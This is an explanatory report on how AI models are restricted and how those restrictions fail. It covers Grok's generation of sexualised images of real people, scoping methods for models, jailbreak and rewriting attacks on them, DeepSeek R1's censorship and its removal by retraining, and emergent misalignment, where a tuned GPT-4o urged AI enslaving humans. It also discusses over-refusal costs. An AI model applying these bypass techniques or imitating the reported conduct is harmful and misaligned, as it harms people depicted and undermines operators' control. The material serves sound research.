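| January, according to Ofcom | No generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothes | Standalone Grok | Virginia alleges that the app and website still made such images (Rankin) |
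| Between January and October 2026 | No pornographic images and no sexually explicit talk from companion chatbots | Standalone Grok, for UK users only | No independent test appears to have been published |

In Reuters' tests, Grok's compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%. With so few requests, a difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. The reporters were also looking for failures, so neither figure measures how often Grok complied in ordinary use. But they had not disguised their requests, and chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable ones. Grok's failures were therefore very different from those of the assistants in OffTopicEval, which mostly failed when a question was disguised.

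Ofcom's statement that standalone Grok had limits from January is hard to reconcile with Reuters' results. The limits may have taken effect after the tests, applied mainly in Britain, or worked badly. The reporters may also have used the private chat inside X rather than the separate app, since the reports mostly refer just to "the chatbot". Only Virginia's lawsuit clearly names the standalone app and website, and a lawsuit's allegations are weaker evidence than a published test.

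### Where the rule runs

If xAI had put a check for forbidden edits in the software that runs the @grok account, the check could not have stopped requests typed into the separate app, because those don't pass through that software. The same check on the server that runs the model for all xAI's products would apply to every request. Training a model to refuse would also cover every product that uses it, and would have some effect even on downloaded copies of models such as DeepSeek's.

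The tests show only how Grok behaved, not where xAI placed its checks. But a reliable refusal trained into the model, or a reliable check on all traffic, would have worked in private chats too. The large difference between public and private results therefore suggests that at least some of the January limits applied only to the public account. xAI had already restricted that account separately in July 2025, when it froze Grok's replies on X but left the private chat running. The freeze stopped the public posts without changing the model.

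A company can also apply a check on a shared server to only some users. SpaceXAI's British limits on pornography apply to people with UK internet addresses, so the same app can block a request in the UK that it would allow in France. To find out how far a restriction extends, testers have to repeat the same requests on every interface, from several countries, and on free and paid accounts.

Restricting one product is appealing because it leaves the others unchanged. A server-wide ban on nudity would have ended the spicy mode that xAI was selling. A ban on sexualizing photos of real people could have left spicy mode in place, although it would sometimes have been misapplied. Software can't reliably tell whether a realistic picture shows a real person, and it can't determine from a photograph whether that person consented. These limits do little to excuse a failure to block a request when the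 user has already said, as Reuters' reporters did, that the person did not consent.

### Regulators of platforms and regulators of models

Regulators faced the same division between interfaces. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block a site. But Ofcom couldn't investigate the making of illegal images in standalone Grok, because Britain's Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots. The Act treated any of those images posted on X like any other post there.

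By October 2026 Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken its duties on illegal content and on handling complaints. If it thinks X has, it will issue a provisional view, which X can contest. During the investigation, Ofcom also discovered that some accounts without an age check could reach pornography on X, and X fixed the problem.

In September 2025, the European Commission asked X about Grok's antisemitic posts, according to SigmaLive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*. In January 2026 it opened a formal case under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* says that one issue is whether X submitted a risk assessment before it deployed Grok's features. The Commission had not announced a decision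 by 3 December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. She argues that X was not entitled to leave Grok out, because it is either part of X or a system related to it. If the Commission agrees, a platform could no longer avoid assessing a chatbot by treating it as a separate product.

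California acted against the developer instead. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, opened an investigation of xAI in mid-January and on 16 January ordered it to stop creating the images or helping others create them (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). He gave the company five days to confirm what steps it was taking. The order did not distinguish between X and the app, so limiting only public posts would not satisfy it. Bonta later told Reuters that stopping would not excuse what xAI had already done, and that his office was seeking confirmation that it had stopped.

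A new EU rule also applies to the AI system, whichever app people use to reach it. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 2027, so it isn't yet clear how the ban will apply to a general chatbot that usually refuses such requests but sometimes grants them.

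Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Rankin reports that Virginia's complaint quotes Grok's published prompts, in which xAI told it to "assume good intent" and placed few restrictions on sexual content. Virginia also alleges that X's statements in January about its new limits were false or misleading, partly because people could still make the images in the app and on the website. SpaceXSI replied that it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok, and that it acts against their accounts and notifies the police. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation, with the number to be proved at trial.

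## Training a model to answer only one kind of request

An operator with access to a model's weights can train the model to refuse everything outside its job, instead of relying on written instructions as xAI largely did with Grok. Lei and colleagues tried fine-tuning in a small trial, and their assistants got worse. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research compared several kinds of training much more thoroughly in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. The trained models refused almost every irrelevant request of a kind included in their training, but they often answered irrelevant requests of other kinds.

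The researchers call the task scoping. A scoped model has to recognise whether a request is in-domain, answer it well if it is, and refuse it otherwise. If D is the set of in-domain requests, R is the set of possible answers and ⊥ stands for a refusal, then the model should be a function f such that:

f(q) is in R if q is in D, and f(q) = ⊥ if q is not in D.

A scoped model, which is trained to answer only one kind of request, has failed if it refuses everything it should but gives worse answers to the requests it is meant to handle. Ordinary safety training teaches a general assistant to answer almost everything and refuse a small set of dangerous requests. A scoped model should instead refuse almost everything outside a small set, so its training data cannot include examples of every kind of request it should refuse.

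### Five ways to scope a model

The simplest method is a system prompt. Some of the models were limited to sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a text such as a film review is positive or negative. Their two-sentence prompt restricted them to this task and instructed them to reply "I cannot answer that" to anything else. The researchers also used this kind of prompt with all the other methods, in both training and testing, so the results don't show what would happen if an operator later removed it.

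Supervised fine-tuning shows the model requests together with the replies it should give. For an in-domain request, that is the correct answer from the dataset. For an out-of-domain request, it is always "I cannot answer that." The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has a term for each:

L = L_gen + λ × L_rej

In the usual form of such a loss, each term is the average of −log P(desired reply | request) over its examples, so it shrinks as the model gives the desired reply a higher probability. L_gen covers the in-domain examples and L_rej the out-of-domain ones. The researchers set λ to 1, so the two terms count equally. They used LoRA, which trains small sets of additional weights and takes less compute than adjusting all of the model's own weights.

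Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same request. For an in-domain request, the correct answer is the better reply and "I cannot answer that" is the worse one. For an out-of-domain request, the preference is reversed. Training makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Unlike fine-tuning, DPO therefore includes examples of what not to say.

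The probe leaves the language model unchanged. As the model processes a request, the software averages the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes) across the whole request, separately for each layer. It joins these averages into one list, which a small neural network uses to accept or refuse the request. If the network accepts, the language model answers as usual. The probe works like an input filter, except that it uses the model's internal state instead of the user's words.

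Circuit breakers also use the internal state, but they change it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, invented the method to stop models producing harmful content, and the IBM team adapted it to irrelevant requests. Let r₀(q) be the original model's internal representation of a request q, taken at certain layers, and r(q) the representation in the model during training. The two terms of the loss are:

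L_gen = ‖r₀(q) − r(q)‖², for in-domain requests

L_rej = max(0, cos(r₀(q), r(q))), for out-of-domain requests

L = α(t) × L_gen + β(t) × L_rej

The first term penalises any change in how the model represents in-domain requests. The second uses the cosine of the angle between the old and new representations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training pushes the cosine down to 0 and then stops, because the max removes any reward for going further. Zou and colleagues chose right angles to make the new representation as useless as possible for producing the original output. The weights α(t) and β(t) change during training. In the original recipe, β starts high and falls by half, while α rises from zero until the two are equal.

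Circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's representations, can make it produce repetitive nonsense instead of a polite refusal. The IBM team asked several versions of a sentiment-analysis model to write a letter to their younger self. The version restricted only by its prompt ignored its instructions and began "Dear Younger Me". The version with circuit breakers repeated "words" and "TV" over and over. The team counted such repetition as a refusal, but an operator would need extra software to detect it and show the customer a more sensible message.

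### Familiar and unfamiliar requests

The most revealing results are for Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, when it had several permitted tasks. In the first setting, called classification and generation, it was allowed to judge sentiment, detect toxic language, summarize, complete texts, write stories and continue dialogues. The requests it was trained to refuse came from only two categories: school maths problems and working out the result of a described function. The researchers then tested it on new requests from those categories and from two it had not seen in training: factual question answering and a mixed set of general requests, such as asking for a recipe.

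All figures in the table are percentages except the answer score, which runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures how well the model did its permitted tasks.

| Method | Answer score | In-domain refused | Familiar out-of-domain refused | Unfamiliar out-of-domain refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 25 | 10 | 70 | 42 |
| Fine-tuning | 46 | 1 | 95 | 28 |
| DPO | 21 | 1 | 100 | 54 |
| Circuit breakers | 25 | 10 | 100 | 79 |
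| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 46 | 7 | 100 | 54 |
| Probe | – | 19 | 100 | 91 |

The fine-tuned model refused 95% of requests of the kinds used to train it, but answered 72% of the unfamiliar requests. An operator who tested it only on the familiar kinds might well release it.

Part of this gap comes from the requests themselves. The model with only a two-sentence prompt had no refusal examples, yet it refused the maths and programming requests much more often than the others. Fine-tuning widened the gap, raising refusals by 25 points in the familiar group and lowering them by 14 points in the unfamiliar group compared with the prompt alone.

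The likely reason is that the training examples fit two different rules. The first is to answer only the six permitted kinds of request, and the second is to refuse only maths and programming. Both rules give the right reply to every training example, so the loss doesn't favour either one. A request for a sandwich recipe is written in ordinary prose and calls for a prose answer, which makes it look more like a permitted request for a story or summary than a forbidden maths problem. The fine-tuned model's results fit the second rule much better than the first.

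The same examples were ambiguous for the probe, but it still refused 91% of unfamiliar requests. It also refused 19% of in-domain requests, so its boundary seems to be so close to the permitted tasks that it excludes some of them. The training examples don't determine where the boundary should go between the requests they cover, and each method places it differently.

### More varied examples of what to refuse

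In the second setting, math and programming, the researchers swapped the two lists. Mistral-7B was trained to do only school math and work out the results of functions, and its refusal examples came from all six text categories.

| Method | Answer score | In-domain refused | Familiar out-of-domain refused | Unfamiliar out-of-domain refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 15 | 16 | 33 | 28 |
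| Fine-tuning | 26 | 0 | 99 | 52 |
| DPO | 23 | 1 | 100 | 78 |
| Circuit breakers | 14 | 16 | 100 | 96 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 27 | 26 | 100 | 64 |
| Probe | – | 4 | 100 | 93 |

Fine-tuning now did better than the prompt on unfamiliar requests, at 52% against 28%. Training on six kinds of refusal example instead of two probably helped, but the permitted tasks also changed, and it is easier to tell a recipe from maths than from story-writing. The figures for unfamiliar requests are also averages over only two categories in each setting, so a different pair could have produced quite different results.

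A separate experiment isolated the effect of variety better by keeping the total number of refusal examples in training at 2,048 while increasing the number of categories they came from, up to four. Sentiment analysis remained the only permitted task. Fine-tuning became much better at refusing unfamiliar requests as variety increased. Circuit breakers had the advantage when there was little variety but tended to lose it as categories were added, perhaps because it is harder to push many kinds of representation away from their original directions at once.

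The variety of examples mattered more than their number. Most methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples, although results varied by task. An operator with a small budget would therefore do better to write a few refusals for each of many subjects than thousands for one subject.

Researchers have found a similar gap when training models to refuse questions they would otherwise answer falsely. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes training a Llama model on refusals to 1,000 questions that led to one kind of false answer, along with 1,000 questions it already answered correctly. The model then refused 82% of new questions of the first kind but only 28% of questions that led to another kind of false answer. The paper's explanation is that the second kind has no consistent internal pattern for the model to learn, so more varied examples might not have closed the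 gap.

Refusal examples also have to resemble what people ask. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024), an earlier project, fine-tuned chatbots on artificial conversations in which the user wandered off the subject. It reported good results on a small set of distractions written by people, but acknowledged that the artificial ones were less natural and easier to detect.

### The price in refused and worse answers

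Suppose an assistant built in the first setting receives 1,000 requests, 900 of them in-domain and 100 of an unfamiliar out-of-domain kind. At the rates in the first table, the probe would wrongly refuse 171 requests and wrongly answer 9, while the fine-tuned model would wrongly refuse 9 and wrongly answer 72. If out-of-domain answers only waste some computing time, a company would probably prefer fine-tuning, because the probe would refuse 162 more legitimate requests to block 63 more out-of-domain ones. The probe would be the better choice if an out-of-domain answer could do real damage.

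The probe's over-refusal rate was much lower in the second setting, at 4%, so the rate depends heavily on the task. Circuit breakers refused the same share of in-domain requests as the prompt alone did, 10% in one setting and 16% in the other. The method is designed to leave the model's handling of those requests unchanged, including any tendency to refuse them by mistake.

Combining methods can also combine their faults. Running circuit-breaker training after fine-tuning preserved the fine-tuned model's good answers, but in the second setting it raised refusals of in-domain requests from 0% to 26%. Yunis and colleagues call this result surprising but don't explain it.

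Fine-tuning had the best answer scores of any single method. Some of that improvement may come from format, since only fine-tuning trained the model directly to imitate reference answers, and the researchers scored most tasks by how closely the wording overlapped with such an answer, a measure they call a rough proxy. Still, the training that teaches refusal also teaches the model to answer in the style an operator wants.

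### Users who try to get past the training

Those tests included no attempts to get around the restriction, but in a longer version of the study under the same title, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) also attacked the scoped versions of Mistral-7B. They assumed an attacker who could send any message but could not change the system prompt or the weights. The attacks included false instructions, misleading examples, disguised requests, harmless conversation before the request, and a second language model that kept rewriting a request until it got past the restriction.

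The prompt and fine-tuning did badly, even though the refusal examples now covered six categories. DPO also had many failures. The probe resisted well but again refused too many in-domain requests, and in one test it resisted unfamiliar requests less well after a single permitted exchange. Circuit breakers, with or without fine-tuning first, best balanced refusing out-of-domain requests with answering in-domain ones, but the researchers concluded that no method was close to perfect. They tested the automated attack on only ten requests per category because it took a lot of resources to run, so its results are weak evidence of which method is best.

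One kind of disguise appeared to get past every method, but the replies were mostly generic greetings or nonsense, which would have been useless to an attacker. Counting every reply that isn't a refusal as a success can make an attack look more useful than it is.

In the same version, Yunis and colleagues tried to explain why circuit breakers held up better by comparing each model's internal representations before and after training, at every layer and text position. Fine-tuning and DPO mainly changed representations at the end of the context, just before the reply begins, whereas circuit breakers changed them throughout. The researchers suggest that training which alters only the end leaves "cracks" for an attacker to exploit.

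This is plausible because the fine-tuning loss depends only on the reply, so a change just before the reply can be enough to turn an answer into a refusal. But the comparison measures the angle between old and new representations, which circuit-breaker training is designed to increase. A large change on that measure shows that the training worked as intended, but not necessarily that the model is harder to attack. The change from circuit breakers was also much smaller for unfamiliar requests. The location of the change doesn't explain all of the earlier results either, because DPO also altered mainly the end of the context but refused unfamiliar requests far more often than fine-tuning did.

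Circuit breakers had looked stronger in their original role of blocking harmful requests. Zou and colleagues used them to reduce Mistral-7B's average compliance with such requests from 76.7% to 9.8%, in tests that included plainly worded requests and nine kinds of attack. Yunis and colleagues think scoping may be harder because the line between relevant and irrelevant requests is more complicated than the line between safe and unsafe ones. The original claims may also have been too optimistic. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) got past the method every time with an attack that needs access to the model's internal inputs, which ordinary chatbot users don't have.

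Circuit breakers are also difficult to set up. Small differences in the length of training changed performance a lot, and the best layers to target differed between models. The researchers therefore recommend that operators start with fine-tuning or a probe unless their refusal examples vary very little. That advice suits a shop's AI assistant better than a product that people will have strong reasons to attack.

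### Small models and tidy requests

The IBM study's models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). Larger models within that range generally did better, and the probe worked poorly on the smallest. Much larger models may already need less help. In OffTopicEval, the far larger Qwen-3 235B refused almost all plain off-topic questions with only a detailed prompt, so the 42% and 28% for Mistral-7B with a two-sentence prompt are a poor guide to what prompts can do now. But capability doesn't guarantee that a model will stay within its limits, since the most capable models in Caldwell's tests of AI agents on security tasks varied widely in how well they did so.

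The requests were also usually easier to categorize than real ones, because most came from a research collection in which each request states its task, such as summarizing an article. The study's closest test of borderline requests was allowing one narrow task, such as summarizing news, while refusing other summaries. Most methods succeeded when the training included refusals of those other summaries. Circuit breakers and the probe did fairly well even when it didn't.

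The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if its first 30 characters contained a word such as "cannot", "sorry" or "don't". This method agreed with their own judgment on a small sample, but it could still misclassify some replies. One permitted task was continuing a dialogue, and a valid line such as "Sorry I'm late" would count as a refusal. The probe's figures don't have this problem, because its accept or refuse decision is recorded directly.

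*Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to four models that handle images, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. When biology was the permitted subject, models given only a prompt refused at most 2.5% of out-of-domain questions, as judged by people. After fine-tuning on 200 in-domain and 200 out-of-domain examples, they refused between 25.5% and 90.5%, depending on the model.

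Their own method adds a refusal signal to the model's internal activations while it runs. They find the signal by comparing the activations for an out-of-domain question on its own with those for the same question followed by a refusal. On one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised refusals of out-of-domain questions to 95%, compared with 54% for fine-tuning. An early version achieved a similar rate but also refused 97% of in-domain questions. Adding a gate that learns when to leave the activations unchanged cut in-domain refusals to 0.5%. However, the test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so the results don't show whether the method would close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar requests.

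Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, use no refusal examples, which avoids the problem of choosing them. Their software breaks a model's internal state at each layer into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. It learns from in-domain text which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next, and flags a request if the sequence is unusual. In tests on models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, requests on quite different subjects were much easier to detect than requests in the same style with a slightly different purpose. On a collection with 150 narrowly defined purposes, the smaller model's results were much worse because many of those purposes activated the same features.

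OpenAI's IH-Challenge training used the prompt to specify the permitted subject, so an operator could change the subject by editing the prompt. A model trained to answer questions on only one subject would need new examples and more training to switch to another.

### Limits on the output or on the ability

A high refusal rate on test requests doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse a request nobody has tried. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) aim for a mathematical upper bound on the probability that a model will produce out-of-domain text, even when a user is trying to make it do so. Such a bound would be more useful to an operator than another benchmark percentage, provided the operator can define the domain well enough for the bound to cover the outputs that matter.

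Others want to restrict what the model can do rather than what it is willing to say. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, propose giving each request only as much of the model as it needs, since refusal training and filters leave the unwanted ability in the weights. Their method rewrites a large weight matrix as a sum of simple parts and uses only the first g of them:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

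Each b is a column of numbers and each a is a row. A low g limits the calculations the model can perform, and the highest setting restores the trained model's full ability. Unlike permanent removal, adjusting g lets one model serve users with different permissions. But a component still has to choose g for each request, and if a disguised request causes it to choose a high setting, the restricted ability becomes available again.

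An operator could also try to permanently remove the unwanted skills from the model. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) examines pruning, which deletes parts of a network, as a way to turn a general model into a smaller, specialised one. It tentatively finds that pruning works better than training a small model from scratch. However, a single skill is often spread across many parts of the network that also support other skills, so pruning can't remove only the unwanted ones. A bank that wants to stop its assistant from writing recipes has little reason to accept damage to the assistant's other skills.

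## Restrictions lost or removed by further training

Further training can remove refusals that a model learned in earlier training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that avoids subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, and let anyone download its weights. In February the American search company Perplexity released a retrained copy that would discuss those subjects. Operators can also remove a restriction accidentally when they fine-tune a model for an unrelated purpose.

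### What DeepSeek filtered and what it trained in

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, report that since 2023 generative AI in China has had to uphold "core socialist values", and that services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of them and GPT-4o refused none. ChatGLM, a Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused 10%. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its lower rate, and Pan and Xu say their comparison can't establish the cause.

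DeepSeek restricted R1 in two places. One is a filter on its own service, which the company describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). After each exchange, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to another DeepSeek model, V3, along with eleven safety standards, and the service uses V3's assessment to decide whether to retract the answer. The standards don't name any political topics, but one requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), filters in the official app interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and Taiwan's political status.

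People who download R1 don't get this filter. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harm and ethics without the filter, and to 8.5% with it. When the testers added known jailbreaks to the questions, the rates were 85.9% without the filter and 4.3% with it. The filter also raised the share of ordinary test questions that R1 rejected from 5.6% to 27.3%. DeepSeek advises other companies that host R1 to add a similar filter.

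R1's weights also carry a restriction on Chinese politics, which those questions didn't cover. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 questions that R1 avoided but that three American models did not treat as unsafe. Since they kept only the questions R1 avoided, its 100% failure rate on that set was guaranteed. For a fairer measure, they had a model write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 avoided every question on 66 of the topics. On the least restricted topic, the Great Leap Forward, it still avoided two thirds of the questions.

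R1 rarely refused outright. In 97.3% of the 10,030 cases it gave a stock answer favourable to China, and it skipped the reasoning it normally writes before answering. A tester who counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of this behaviour. Pan and Xu identified refusals by set phrases in short replies, which may be one reason the refusal rate they reported for DeepSeek was so much lower. They also found that about 22% of its answers were completely inaccurate.

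R1 can also leave things out of its answers after reasoning about them. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. For nearly all of the topics, the reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords than the answers did.

The trained restriction was weaker in some languages. When Naseh and colleagues translated their questions, R1 avoided answering almost all of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. DeepSeek may have included few Farsi examples when it trained the restriction, but nobody outside the company can check.

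### Copies of R1 that behaved differently

DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples generated with R1, a process called distillation. Naseh and colleagues found that each of the six avoided at most 0.3% of the 10,030 questions. Fortune (2025) ran one of them on a laptop, and it answered questions about the Tiananmen massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs. It did not answer when asked whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad, although it answered the same question about Donald Trump.

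Distillation can preserve a restriction. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's evasive answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, and a small Qwen model trained on the resulting set avoided 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. Its maths and science scores hardly fell. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples therefore probably contained very few evasive answers, whether or not the company meant to leave them out.

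However, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found refusals on a wide range of Chinese political subjects in the largest distilled model (70 billion parameters), where Naseh and colleagues had found almost none. Rager and colleagues searched for subjects the model would refuse instead of using a fixed list of questions, and counted a subject as forbidden if the model refused at least half of a few requests about it. Their search could find refusals on narrow subjects that made little difference to an average over 10,030 questions.

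Whether a restriction holds can also depend on which company hosts the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers to 100 questions on Chinese subjects with those of mostly Western models. The publicly released R1 differed markedly from them, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. This result is hard to reconcile with a restriction in the weights unless Amazon runs altered weights or changes the text that reaches the model. The comparison can't distinguish between these two explanations.

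The same thing happened more recently with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. For *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), researchers sent it questions about companies' annual reports. Moonshot's API rejected 20 of them as "high risk", but the model answered all 20 when the researchers sent them through a reseller that passed them on to Moonshot's own systems. A filter applied only to requests sent directly to Moonshot's API would explain this, and retraining the model wouldn't have changed that filter.

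### How Perplexity made R1 1776

Perplexity couldn't remove R1's political restriction just by hosting the model without DeepSeek's filter, so it retrained the weights and called the result R1 1776. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text about them in several languages. It used the classifier to collect 40,000 user prompts, then fine-tuned R1 on those prompts paired with factual answers.

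Accounts of the 40,000 prompts differ. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* says they had previously triggered censored answers, whereas *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* says only that the classifier marked them as sensitive. If the second account is right, R1 may already have answered some of them properly. Perplexity said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts of the work, but it did not disclose where the answers came from, according to The Decoder. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the new training data is itself slanted.

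Perplexity tested *R1 1776*, its further-trained version of R1, on more than 1,000 questions in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. On the model's download page, Perplexity says that it removed the censorship and that the model did as well as R1 on tests of maths and reasoning.

Independent tests support the first claim, with one important exception. Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 of their questions to R1 1776 through Perplexity's API, and it avoided none of them. But they also had AI judges compare its answers with those they had obtained from the original R1. GPT-4.1 judged R1 1776 more accurate in only 42% of comparisons, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 37.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter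 08, a manifesto for political reform. According to GPT-4.1, he was neither. AI judges make mistakes, but these two agreed. A test for evasion like Perplexity's could easily miss a fluent answer that gets the facts wrong.

The exception concerns a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. Rager and colleagues tested it at its normal numerical precision and with each weight stored in 8 bits. Storing weights in fewer bits, called quantization, makes a model cheaper to run, and engineers expect it to change the model's behaviour very little. The normal-precision version refused none of the Chinese political subjects they had identified. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of them, and when asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, it said it could not answer.

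A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company had tested the full-precision version during development but was running the 8-bit version on its API. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues may have found no refusals on the same API because they tested it after the fix, or because they used the larger model.

Rounding might restore an old restriction like this because fine-tuning often changes each weight only slightly. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.500 to 0.503 and quantization then rounds every weight to the nearest 0.01, the weight returns to 0.50 and the change is lost. Other weights will cross a rounding boundary and end up further from their old values than fine-tuning had moved them, so the effect on behaviour is hard to predict. Rager and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their result still shows that an operator has to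 test the exact version its customers will use. A bank that adds a restriction by fine-tuning could presumably lose it through quantization.

### Refusals weakened by harmless examples

Perplexity wanted to change what R1 refused, but customers can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that chat models became more willing to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets of ordinary requests and helpful answers. Fine-tuning on harmful examples weakened their refusals more. The models tested are now several generations old, so the sizes of these effects are a poor guide to current models, but fine-tuning can still weaken refusals.

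A later paper by Qi, Panda and colleagues, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which appeared at ICLR in 2025, proposed an explanation. They argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer (tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time). To test this, they took harmful answers and compared a safety-trained model with the version it had been before safety training. For each position k in an answer y to a request x, they measured how far apart the two models' predictions were:

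d(k) = KL( P_trained(next token | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(next token | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. It was large at the first few positions and much smaller after that. Once an answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the model without safety training would have.

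They also found that a model with no safety training usually went on to refuse if its answer already began with words like "I cannot". Even a base model's training text contains many refusals, so the model can already continue one, and safety training can do well on ordinary tests by teaching only the opening. But anything that gets the model past its opening without a refusal may get the rest of the answer as well.

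This would explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens restrictions. The examples in a typical customer-service dataset all begin by helping, so training on them makes helpful openings more likely for every kind of request. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the early tokens most, which are the ones refusals depend on. In the scoping experiments at IBM, fine-tuning likewise mainly changed the model's internal state just before the reply.

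In R1, however, the opening of a response does not seem to fully determine whether the model refuses. Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model almost always skipped its reasoning when it refused. But when they made it skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests, it refused only three. Skipping the reasoning made an apology somewhat more likely, but the model's response still depended on the request.

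Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first is to train the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, so that it learns to stop partway through. The second limits how much later fine-tuning can alter the opening. Let r be a token's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original. Their method multiplies the usual training signal for that token by:

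weight = 2 / (1 + r^β)

When training starts, r is 1 and the weight is 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning. As the new model gives the token a higher probability than the original did, the weight falls, and a larger β makes it fall faster. A token that has become three times as likely gets a weight of 0.2 with β = 2, but about 0.95 with β = 0.1. Using a large β for the first few tokens and a small one afterwards protects the opening of the answer and lets the rest change.

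Both remedies made the tested models more robust, but the second works only if the person doing the fine-tuning uses it. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers can impose it on every customer, whereas someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

An operator who tunes a restricted model on, say, its support transcripts should run the same refusal tests before and after, including tests on subjects absent from the transcripts. Adding some refusals to the training data is an easy precaution, though the IBM results suggest the refusals should cover many subjects.

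### Bad code and bad advice

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in ways that a refusal test wouldn't detect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not warn the user about them. The training data contained nothing about ethics or AI, yet the tuned model sometimes told users that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice in reply to innocent questions. On a small set of questions chosen to elicit such answers, it gave them about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

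Their comparison models help rule out some explanations. A model trained on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to cause the change. Neither did a model trained on examples in which the assistant gave the same flawed code to users who had asked for it for a computer security class. The change seems to depend on whether the examples portray an assistant that harms people who trust it. The model trained on flawed code was also much more likely to refuse harmful requests than one deliberately trained to accept them, so it hadn't simply lost its safety training.

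One explanation is that when a model's new training examples all come from an assistant that quietly sabotages its users, the easiest way to fit them may be to become more like that kind of character in general. This resembles what probably happened to Grok in July 2025. OpenAI researchers later found support for this explanation in a tuned GPT-4o, where a pattern of internal activity linked to morally dubious characters had become stronger. They could largely reverse the change by training the model on a few hundred good examples.

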